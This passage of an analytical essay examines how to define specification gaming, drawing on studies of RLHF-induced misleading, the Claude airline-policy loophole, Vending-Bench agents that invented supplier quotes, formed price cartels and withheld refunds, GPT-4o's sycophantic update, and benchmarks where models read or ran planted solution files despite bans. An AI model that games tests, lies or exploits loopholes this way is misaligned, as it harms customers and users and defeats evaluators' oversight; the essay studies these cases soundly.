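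Later work has cast doubt on part of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that assigned the reward never saw the passages. A language model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it has little chance to learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Wen's team replied that hurried people really do evaluate long texts with limited information.

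The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It weakens the objection to the designer-approval definition less, because that objection requires only that people often accept wrong outputs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human part of the study, in which reviewers accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs even before RLHF.

More recent studies also find high rates of false approval. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, and experts then checked it. The experts caught only 44% of the planted errors, even though no system had trained against these experts or shaped the errors to get past them. They also objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

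A designer's confidence also does not show whether her approval is sound. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced one group's assistant with a deceptive one. Accuracy fell to around 20% among participants who had not watched the relevant parts of the video, but people reported about the same confidence as before.

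Legal training does not prevent false approval either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) includes a court case in which a lawyer cited precedents that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside. The citations were unsatisfactory even before the appeal court looked at them. Yet a definition that counts only a designer's actual verdicts implies that when an AI system's solution fools her, it is not specification gaming until somebody tells her.

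### Fewer rejections, more failures

Actual verdicts are an especially poor measure when a system trains against the people who give them. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 high-scoring solutions, of which 200 defeat the designer's purpose. Her reviewers reject 150 of those 200 and accept everything else. The developers then train the system on the reviewers' verdicts and collect another 1,000 high-scoring solutions. (All the numbers are invented.)

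| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that defeat the purpose | 200 | 300 |
| Of these, rejected | 150 | 90 |
| Of these, accepted | 50 | 210 |
| Gaming, counted by actual rejections | 15% | 9% |
| Real failures | 20% | 30% |

After training, failures have increased by half and false approvals have more than quadrupled. Yet if gaming is whatever the reviewers actually reject, it has fallen by two fifths. The share of solutions that reviewers reject equals the share that fail multiplied by the share of failures that reviewers catch, which is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 before training and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 after it. The reviewers would have had to catch at least half of the 300 failures to keep the number of rejections from falling.

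A similar problem arises when the reviewer is a language model. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) explains that developers keep whatever an automated judge scores highly, so selection will find any wrong outputs that satisfy the judge. It cites an experiment by Zhou in which a judge passed more and more answers during training while the answers' true accuracy stayed flat. Even when asked to reason step by step about an answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

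A defender can reply that the definition is worded "would reject", not "rejects". Reviewers who understood all the solutions would reject 200 before training and 300 after it, so the definition gives the right numbers. This is a good reply, but it makes the definition harder to apply. A reviewer's opinion is then only evidence of what she would think if she understood, and that evidence gets worse as the system learns to please her.

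The designer can check the evidence by examining a random sample of *accepted* solutions much more carefully. In the example, reviewers accept 850 solutions before training, 50 of which are failures, and 910 after training, 210 of which are failures. Checking 100 accepted solutions this way would find about 6 failures before training and about 23 after, so the designer would see that the results had got worse.

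The second check has to use different evidence from the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, although many errors are still fairly easy to catch today. Similar reviewers who look again in the same way may therefore find very little. The depth cues in the robot-hand experiment worked because they gave the evaluators new information.

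The example also assumes that reviewers never reject a good solution. If the reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would reject 88 of the 200 failures in the first batch and 80 of the 800 good solutions. They would count 168 cases of gaming, or 16.8%, which is fairly close to the true failure rate of 20% even though almost half of those cases would be good solutions and the count would miss 112 failures.

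Reviewers can also reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI models that review changes to computer programs, recorded whether a review named the behaviour that a failing test had exposed. The reason matters to a developer who has to repair the program, but under the designer-approval definition, a rejection counts whatever the reason.

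### Refusing a solution that serves the purpose

A *false rejection* is the opposite mistake, in which a designer refuses a solution that serves her purpose. False rejections are becoming more important as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with their solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

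The model's score looked worse at first because the team marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. The specialists had known what the model answered and had a good goal, a correct calculation, but they were mistaken about whether the answers met it. They could correct this mistake because they cared more about the calculation than about their first verdict.

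*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports false rejections on a larger scale. Physicists audited six well-known benchmarks, including three whose questions come from public exercises and examinations. On those three, they examined 152 cases in which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 148 to faults in the benchmark or the grading and only 4 to the model. This proportion doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole, because the auditors chose questions that the model had always failed. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was the equivalent expression √6P/18.

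These cases show that experts and their answer keys can be wrong, but they are not false accusations of gaming. Under the designer-approval definition, only a high-scoring solution can be gaming, and these answers failed. A false accusation requires a legitimate solution whose high score looks suspicious.

One such solution comes from quantum optics. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the equipment in his laboratory, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals that produce pairs of photons. It searched for arrangements that entangle photons in complex ways. Krenn gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair with three-dimensional entanglement. In his simplified picture, both photons in such a pair are red, both are green or both are blue. He therefore assumed that two pairs could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he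 came back after a week, the program had found an arrangement that reached ten dimensions.

Krenn had good reason to be suspicious, because a result above a supposedly absolute limit often means that a program has found a bug. Dharna and colleagues also describe how DeepMind's FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. But Krenn's program had found real physics. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, he realized that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never heard of. Either crystal in the program's arrangement could have produced all the photons, and this uncertainty provided the extra dimension. The discovery led to a new connection between quantum experiments and graph theory, and several laboratories have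 since confirmed some of the resulting predictions.

Dharna and colleagues write in their introduction that experiments like this were "initially dismissed as impossible", but Krenn himself reports that he was puzzled by the result and investigated it. Suppose he had instead deleted it on the first day as an obvious bug. If the designer's actual verdict settled the matter, the program would have gamed its specification, even though Krenn would have approved the result after a week's study. It is clearly better to use the verdict he would have reached after that study.

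False rejections are also harder to discover than false approvals. A bad solution that the designer accepts may fail when she uses it, but if she rejects a good one, nobody uses it and she may never learn of her mistake. A person who suspects gaming because a result seems impossible should therefore find out how the system achieved it before deciding, as Krenn did.

### When the designer never considered the case

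Often the designer has no view, unlike in the cases so far, where she had one that more information might change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that specifications rest on assumptions that designers rarely make explicitly, many of them details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

A task from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) can be adapted to test how the definition should treat actions that the instructions don't address. In the paper, AI models play text games and can also open files on a simulated computer. In one game, Wordle, the player has a limited number of guesses to find a hidden five-letter word and learns from each guess which letters are right. The instructions tell the model to follow the rules of the game but don't say whether it may read other files.

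In the original, Roth and colleagues had deliberately put the answer in a file and had decided beforehand that reading it was a hack. Suppose instead that a developer uses the same instructions to find out how well models can work out a word from clues. She hasn't noticed that an earlier program left two files in the working directory, one containing the hidden word and the other listing every word the game accepts. One model opens the answer file and wins on its first guess. Another uses the word list to choose sensible guesses and wins on its third. The developer has never considered that a model might do either.

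The simplest ruling is that neither model was gaming and both won honestly, because a designer who has no objection has not rejected anything. This can seem fair to the models, which had no warning. Roth and colleagues found that all five models they tested hacked less often when the instructions explicitly forbade it, though they did not stop entirely, so leaving hacking unmentioned probably leads to some of it.

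Fairness matters for assigning blame, but the designer-approval definition does not assign blame. Designers usually close the loopholes they think of, so most exploits are ones they never considered. Nobody foresaw the Lego flip, for example. If designers were taken to approve of everything they had not ruled out, very few behaviors would count as specification gaming.

One could say instead that each case is indeterminate, because the definition depends on an attitude the designer doesn't have. This seems right for the word list. A developer who only wants to test reasoning from clues might be happy for the model to use a list, but one who also wants to test vocabulary would not. If the developer has never distinguished these aims, there may be no fact about which one she has.

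Reading the answer file defeats the purpose of a guessing game even if the developer never thought about files, so the developer's silence doesn't seem to leave that case undecided. Physicists faced a comparable choice in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, where some benchmark questions left out an assumption needed to reach the intended answer. For two benchmarks, the auditors repaired questions where they could, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition, and dropped a question only if they found no defensible repair. On one benchmark of 50 questions, they repaired 29 and dropped one, though some of the repairs corrected wrong solutions instead of filling gaps. When a specification leaves something out, then, a competent reader can often fill the gap from context.

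**It depends on what the designer would have said.** Aristotle proposed this ruling for the law in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10). He argued that human affairs are so varied that any general law will go wrong in some cases, through no fault of the law or the lawgiver. When a case arises that the lawgiver overlooked, a fair-minded judge should decide as the lawgiver would have decided if he had been present, and as he would have legislated if he had known of the case. Aristotle called this correction equity.

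The comparison is close because a reward function is also a general rule for cases that its author can't list in advance. The developer would have ruled out the answer file if anybody had mentioned it. In the tokamak case, nobody had barred the controller from using the extra coils, but according to Riedmiller a human engineer would never have used them that way. The physicists would also have ruled out that use if somebody had asked them beforehand.

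The legal scholar Max Radin attacked this kind of reasoning in his article "Statutory Interpretation" (1930), at a time when courts often claimed to follow the legislature's intention. He argued that a few people draft a law and hundreds vote on it, and that they are very unlikely all to have had the same particular situations in mind. For a case that nobody foresaw, there is no shared intention to find, and a judge who claims to have found one is making the decision himself. James Landis replied in the same journal that legislative records often reveal what the lawmakers meant.

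Radin's point about the number of people involved applies to many AI specifications. For TheoPhysEval, specialists contributed the physics problems, and other team members adjusted them and converted many of the answers to numbers. If one company trains a model, another writes the model's standing instructions, and a user types a request, the specification has at least three authors, who may never have met. Asking what "the designer" would have said about a file assumes that all of them would have agreed.

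Radin's deeper point applies even to a developer who works alone, since she had no intention about the files either. But a person can have a purpose without having an intention about every case. The developer set up the game to see whether models could work out a word from clues, and this purpose excludes reading the answer. So Radin's objection does not defeat the third ruling for the answer file. It is much stronger for the word list, because her purpose is compatible with either allowing or forbidding its use, and anyone who says what she "would have said" is deciding for her.

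**The last ruling is to ask the developer and accept her answer.** This avoids guesswork and gives a definite result for the word list. Chandra and colleagues faced a similar problem. After the final runs, an automated check showed that two of their physics problems had not fully specified which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. The grading key allows for the choices the models made.

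That was a reasonable decision, but a stricter team could have insisted on its usual convention, and the same answers would then have been wrong. The developer's answer to a new question can also depend on its wording. She might say yes if a colleague asks whether the model may consult a dictionary, but no if he asks whether it may read files left over from an earlier program, even though both questions are about the same word list. If her reply determines whether the model gamed the task, then so does the colleague's wording. It would also be odd to say that a model gamed its task on Monday because of something the developer first decided on Friday.

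The rulings are more useful together. If the purpose of the task already excludes a solution, as with the answer file, the person classifying it can call it gaming without waiting for a verdict. They should classify it as "undecided" when the purpose leaves the matter open, as with the word list, and the developer should then decide, write the decision into the instructions and apply it to later runs. The tokamak team changed its specification after the physicists objected. The team removed the controller's access to the extra coils and retrained it, and the new controller held the plasma without straining the machine.

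## Checking whose interests the approval serves

The tokamak case was easy to settle because the physicists objected and the team that had trained the controller went along with them. Often the people who share the designer's role want different things, and some of them benefit from their own verdict. A designer may also like a solution because its drawbacks fall on somebody else. More information would not change her mind in that case, because she already knows what the system did and it suits her.

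### The airline upgrade

Sierra, a company that builds AI customer-service agents, publishes the benchmark τ²-bench. In its airline section, an agent must follow a written policy when serving simulated passengers. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but it lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabins if their flights stay the same.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, combined the two rules when a distressed passenger wanted to fly two days later. It worked out that it could upgrade him to economy and then change his flights, since economy tickets allow changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report that came with the model, also describes a cruder route, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". According to Anthropic, empathy seemed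 to drive the behaviour. The model's reasoning about a passenger who had to rebook after a death in the family included the words "This is heartbreaking".

The benchmark's answer key expected a refusal, so these solutions failed. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and praised it as creative problem solving, though it added that clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic's system card was less approving. It described the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome the policy's writers had meant to prevent and noted a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

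Anthropic also corrected the airline test, sent the corrections to the benchmark's authors and reported both sets of scores:

| Model | Original airline test | Corrected airline test | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

(A footnote elsewhere in the system card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original test.)

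Anthropic had a stake in the case it was judging. If the upgrade is legitimate, the benchmark marked a good answer wrong and the company's new model should have scored higher. Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original test and led it by more than ten points on the corrected one.

The loophole can't explain the whole rise, however. The corrections also addressed several other faults in the tasks and the grading. Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, although the system card describes only Opus 4.5 using the loophole. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University site, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the test's first version. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces a later edition, reports that the company adopted fixes from many outsiders, including several from Anthropic. Neither company's account explains whether the corrected test accepts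 the upgrade or closes the loophole.

Some of Anthropic's conduct also counts against reading its approval as self-serving. It kept the airline scores out of the main table comparing Opus 4.5 with Google's and OpenAI's models, advised against using the airline section for such comparisons, and published the less flattering description itself. A stake in the outcome is a reason to check a verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong.

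The designer-approval definition has a difficulty here even before anyone disagrees. It covers only solutions that score well, and the upgrade failed the original test. But the written policy is part of the specification too, and the upgrade complied with its wording. If the policy is the measure, the result depends on who counts as the designer:

- Sierra wrote the policy and the answer key and expected a refusal, so for Sierra the upgrade was gaming.
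- The passenger, who is the user, got what he asked for and would accept it.
- Anthropic, the developer, called it legitimate in one document and a departure from the spirit of the instructions in another.
- The airline doesn't exist, and a real one could go either way. If it bars changes in order to make people pay for flexibility, the upgrade serves its purpose, because the passenger pays the difference in fare. It would probably mind if the agent then moved him back to basic economy and refunded the difference, a step that the system card mentions as an option.

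The parties in this list can agree on every fact about the booking and still give different verdicts without any of them being mistaken, because they want different things from it.

Here the disagreement was at least easy to resolve. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy included a statement that its aim was to prevent any path to a modification. This solution works when one party has the authority to write the policy and is willing to explain its purpose.

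### Profit from a vending machine

In the airline case, nobody outside the arrangement suffered much, but in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the evaluation company Andon Labs, the model can earn money at other people's expense. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make a profit. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and receives refund requests from customers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete.

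The instructions in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tell the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Radio Royal, a news site, quotes a blunter line from the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6: "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

Opus 4.6 finished its solo runs in 2026 with an average of $8,017.59. Radio Royal reports $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. It told one supplier that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 for a packet of chips, but Andon Labs found that it had invented these quotes, according to Inc. Claude World, an unofficial site about the model, reports that it won a 40% discount from a supplier by posing as a loyal customer who bought from nobody else. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and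 estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

Claude Opus 5, released later in 2026, averaged $11,181.87 alone, a record when it came out. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds some details:

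- The model broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.
- At one point it recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. It later made similar proposals anyway, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices.
- Over the six Arena games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one game it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and computation, since there was no clear penalty.

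The agents could report problems to the fictional company's management, but every report got the same automatic reply, which said only that somebody might act on it.

Andon Labs wrote the instructions and chose the score in this case, but it disapproves of the lying and price-fixing that followed. Nobody told the models to do either, though an instruction to do whatever it takes, taken literally, allows both. The Arena's description adds that agents may collaborate and trade, and money from a cartel counts towards the final balance like any other money. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the cartels and the lies about refunds as part of "a concerning trend" in Claude models since Opus 4.6.

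Andon Labs therefore rejected the conduct but kept both models' balances on the leaderboard and reported the misconduct next to them. This is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to know both how well a model can run a business and how it behaves when profit is the only stated goal. But the designer-approval definition requires a single verdict and, as in the tokamak case, doesn't specify whether that verdict should depend on the result or on how the system achieved it.

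Suppose a real owner puts such an agent in charge of her vending machines. (Andon Labs has moved in this direction with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems start real businesses and compete for profit, so far on a small scale. One business, Santa Picked Up, showed four sales and a loss of $177.) The owner reads every email, understands that the agent has formed a cartel and ignored valid complaints, and is pleased with the money. She isn't mistaken about the system's behaviour or her goal, so under the definition her agent has not gamed its specification. The definition doesn't consider whether the customers who paid too much approve, because they didn't set the specification.

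A defender might correctly reply that a sensible owner would often object, because she could be taken to court over a cartel. But this makes the verdict depend on her chances of getting caught. The same agent sending the same emails would count as gaming only in countries that enforce their competition law. Her objection would also be about her own risk, not the customers.

Honest agents can do just as well, which makes the choice easier for an owner with scruples. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the Arena and still won, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average of the models that Andon Labs compared in September 2026, $15,515, and never lied. (The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up.) But honesty and profit don't reliably go together.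 GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lying to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The owner may well end up with a profitable agent that cheats, and if she doesn't mind, the definition doesn't count the cheating as specification gaming.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

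OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a harder case, because OpenAI approved of it for only a few days and it isn't obvious what kind of error that approval was. The update reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

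The training reward was partly the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

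Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. The company also had no evaluation to measure flattery before a release. It gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

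One explanation is that OpenAI made a mistake and corrected it when it learned more. Another is that it approved of the flattery because customers liked it, and changed its mind when public criticism made the update a liability. A mistaken designer should change her verdict when she learns more about the solution, even if her incentives stay the same, whereas a self-interested one should change it when her incentives change, even if she learns nothing. That weekend, OpenAI saw far more of the model's behaviour, but users also complained. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, thanks everyone who had "spoken up". The withdrawal alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

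OpenAI's earlier commitments are better evidence. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery, and the company had been discussing the risk for some time. The release went against a standard OpenAI had already set, which supports the view that the company made a mistake.

But the mistake was in line with OpenAI's commercial interests. The evidence for releasing the update was that customers liked it, which is good for business, while the evidence against it was a vague feeling among staff. A vague feeling is easier to dismiss when the data favor the more profitable decision, even if nobody intends to put profit first. The most plausible reading is that OpenAI honestly misjudged the update and that its incentives made this mistake more likely than the opposite one. This reading relies on OpenAI's own account, which gives the reasons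 for the decision but not any motives that nobody in the company noticed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems like this even when A/B tests look good, which is a sensible remedy whatever caused the mistake.

If OpenAI was mistaken about the flattery, the definition uses its better-informed verdict, and the model was gaming from the start because it had found a way to earn reward that its developer did not want. But suppose OpenAI had understood the flattery perfectly and kept it because it brought people back to ChatGPT. Then the developer would have approved, as would the users who gave a thumbs-up. With no one in the role of designer to reject the flattery, the definition would not count it as gaming, even though the same answers would still have fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The people harmed would be some of the same users whose ratings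 trained the model.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In a well-known case outside AI, the maker approved of the system's behavior and the regulator did not. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

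People at Volkswagen wrote the software to do this, but an AI system could find the same trick. Suppose managers ask a coding agent for engine software that passes the emissions test without hurting the car's performance, the agent finds the trick, and the managers understand it and are delighted. The managers, who set the agent's task, would say it did the task well, but the regulator, who set the emissions test, would consider the software as clear a case of gaming as the flipped Lego brick.

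The definition can handle this case if it treats the two specifications separately. The software met the managers' specification as they intended, but it gamed the regulator's. The person classifying it makes a mistake only if they use the managers' approval to judge both.

The vending-machine cartel doesn't have this second specification. A law against price-fixing forbids certain conduct but doesn't give the agent a score, and the customers have no test that the agent could pass by trickery. So Volkswagen's software can count as specification gaming under the definition because the regulator disapproves of it, but the cartel doesn't count if the owner is content.

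Volkswagen also hid what the software did, and the vending-machine owner would presumably keep her cartel secret too. Designers have little reason to conceal a solution they expect others to accept, so secrecy is a useful warning sign that an approval is self-serving. Anthropic published the airline loophole together with the model's reasoning. Such openness lets people with other interests challenge the verdict, though it does not prove that the verdict is right.

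### Three replies

A defender of the designer-approval definition can respond to these cases by treating harm as a fault of a different kind from gaming, by making every claim of gaming relative to a named party, or by refusing to count approval that oversteps what the designer owes to other people. The replies give these results:

| Case | Harm is a separate fault | Gaming is relative to a named party | Approval counts only within limits |
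|---|---|---|---|
| Airline upgrade | Gaming if Sierra is the designer; little harm to anyone | Gaming for Sierra, not for the passenger | It wrongs nobody, so the designer's verdict stands |
| Vending-machine cartel with a pleased owner | Not gaming, but harmful and illegal | Not gaming for the owner; the customers set no specification | Gaming, because the owner's approval doesn't count |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Gaming, since an informed OpenAI rejected it; also harmful to some users | Gaming for OpenAI, not for the users who liked it | Gaming, even if OpenAI had chosen to keep it, provided that it owes users candour |
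| Volkswagen's software | Gaming of the regulator's test; also pollution and fraud | Gaming for the regulator, not for Volkswagen | Gaming, whatever Volkswagen thought of it |

**Treating harm as a separate fault** changes the definition least. On this reply, the owner's cartel, like the burglar's safe-opening program, does harm without gaming anything. Evaluators already make this distinction. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers real vending machines run by AI agents, lists reward hacking and scamming customers as separate examples of misbehaviour. The separation also helps identify who has to fix the problem. An owner can rewrite instructions that her agent games, but if she is happy that it cheats customers, somebody else has to stop her.

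Defining gaming by designer approval makes "gaming" a less useful warning. A company could truthfully report that its agents never game their instructions even though they overcharge every customer, and a reader who took this as a sign of safety would be misled. Businesses can make the term cover more of these harms by writing limits into the task. TechRepublic recommends that a profit target come with explicit bans on false claims to suppliers, price coordination with competitors and the refusal of valid refunds. An agent that then formed a cartel would be gaming as well as doing harm, because its owner had made clear that she would reject this. An owner who approves of the cartel won't write that ban, so her agent could form one without gaming.

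Many disputes about gaming are easier to state when we name the party whose approval is meant. The question of whether the airline upgrade was gaming has no answer until we do. It was gaming relative to Sierra's original expectations but not relative to the passenger's wishes, so two people who make these claims don't contradict each other.

However, the defender has to decide which parties qualify. If anyone does, almost every success is gaming relative to someone, as Move 37 would be relative to Lee Sedol. If only people who set a specification qualify, the regulator does but the cartel's customers don't, which brings back the original difficulty with the pleased owner. And even if an engineer knows that the upgrade is gaming relative to one party but not another, she still has to decide whether to train it away.

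The choice of party can be self-serving too. A company could name its users as the designer when they like behavior it would be embarrassed to defend, and name itself when they complain. Choosing the party before seeing the results would guard against this. For the airline test, that would have meant settling in advance whether the benchmark's author or somebody else decided what the policy meant. This safeguard is incomplete, because people within the same party can disagree, as OpenAI's testers and the people who decided on the release did.

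**Limiting which approvals count** is the only one of these replies that counts the cartel as gaming even though the owner is pleased with it. It starts from the familiar idea that a woman can invite a guest into her own house but not into her neighbour's. Likewise, the owner of a vending machine can accept low profits or an odd choice of snacks, because those are her affair, but she can't waive a refund owed to a customer.

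To use this, the defender needs an account of what designers owe to others. The law supplies one for price-fixing, although it differs between countries. Bargaining is less clear. Andon Labs regards asking a supplier for a low price as normal negotiation and inventing a price history as a lie, but plenty of hard bargaining falls between the two. Flattery is even less clear, because some people say they want encouragement.

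The more serious problem is a logical one, that refusing to count the owner's approval does not turn it into a rejection. It leaves the definition without a verdict, so the defender must add a rule that a void approval counts as a rejection. (An impartial idealized designer could supply the missing verdict, but that is a different definition.) With the added rule, the safe-opening program does game the burglar's specification, even though it did exactly what he wanted in the way he had in mind.

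It seems better, then, to apply the idea about permission to excuses instead of to the definition. The owner's approval shows that her agent did what she wanted, but not that she was entitled to want it, and she can't use it to justify refusing a customer a refund. An accurate report on her vending machines would separate harm from gaming and name the party whose instructions were at issue. It would state that the agent did not game its owner's instructions, that it fixed prices and withheld refunds, and that she knew it was doing so.

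## Classifying exploits in environments built to be gamed

DeepMind measured the Lego brick from the wrong point by accident. Researchers who study specification gaming can't rely on such accidents, so they often build a loophole into a task on purpose and watch whether a model uses it. These planted exploits raise a puzzle for the designer-approval definition. The researchers are the task's designers, and they may well be glad when a model uses the loophole, since they learn little from one that no model ever uses. If being glad counts as accepting the solution, then the model hasn't gamed the task under this definition, even though the same researchers publish tables of how often models gamed their tasks.

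A model that copies a planted answer does the same thing as one that copies an answer left behind by mistake, and it may be unable to tell the two apart. This counts against the objection that staged cases aren't real gaming. Dharna and colleagues do exclude from their collection most "highly staged" demonstrations, in which somebody tests whether a model will resort to manipulation or coercion. But they were collecting surprises from research with other aims, and they add that staged cases matter for safety.

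### How planted exploits work

Roth and colleagues built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the source of the Wordle task with the answer file, by adding a *wrapper* to existing text games. The wrapper is a layer of software that every action of the model passes through. It leaves the rules for winning unchanged but adds a simulated file system and a list of exploits that the researchers drew up in advance. For each exploit, a function returns 1 if the model's action triggers it and 0 if not, so nobody has to read transcripts to look for cheating.

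The list has four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, the model can read a file containing the solution or use a bug that it can find by reading the game's source code. For example, the buggy Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and the buggy Sudoku accepts zeros and ignores them when it checks for a win. In two-player games, the model can read the opponent's private instructions in one file and use another to insert text into what the opponent sees.

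Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games, in series of three games each. On average, the models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Of the planted exploits, they used bugs most often (34.8%) and tampered with an opponent's view least often (3.8%). In separate experiments with five models, most cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

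The researchers wrote the list beforehand, so the objection that they had no view about these cases doesn't apply. But an automatic flag doesn't quite match the designer-approval definition. Reading the solution file triggers the flag even if the model then loses, whereas the definition counts a solution as gaming only if it scores well. Roth and colleagues also concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity, or stumble on a bug without understanding it.

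Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks like those people give to real coding agents. They added a folder named "admin" to each task and put the reference solution and the tests inside, as if someone had leaked them by accident. Software logged every access to these files. Five models attempted the tasks under five prompts, which ranged from no warning to a ban on reading the folder.

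With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of the tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general request to avoid "hacking vulnerability", to 5.7% with a hint about an information leak, and to zero with an instruction to stay away from solutions and tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the general request, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt forbade opening them.

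The team notes that these are minimum rates of cheating, because they don't count cases where a model finds a loophole nobody planted. The rates also depend heavily on which loopholes the researchers chose to plant. Four of the models exploited 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

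The percentages are also weaker evidence than they appear that the models knew the files were off limits. The team says a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the wording they print only explains what the solutions and tests are for. This matters in judging one run that had no warning. Claude Opus 5 found the tests, which included a full reference program, and wrote a matching one. In its final report, it told the user what it had done and offered to start again without the file. The log counts this as a hack. A benchmark author would refuse the answer because it doesn't show whether the model could have written the program unaided, but by disclosing what it had done, the model left that decision to the person entitled to make it. Gemini, by contrast, had received the general warning when it persuaded itself that using the leaked solution was legitimate. GLM-5.2, under the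 ban on reading, ran the leaked scripts and then observed that the instruction did not mention *running* them.

### Gaming that no single run reveals

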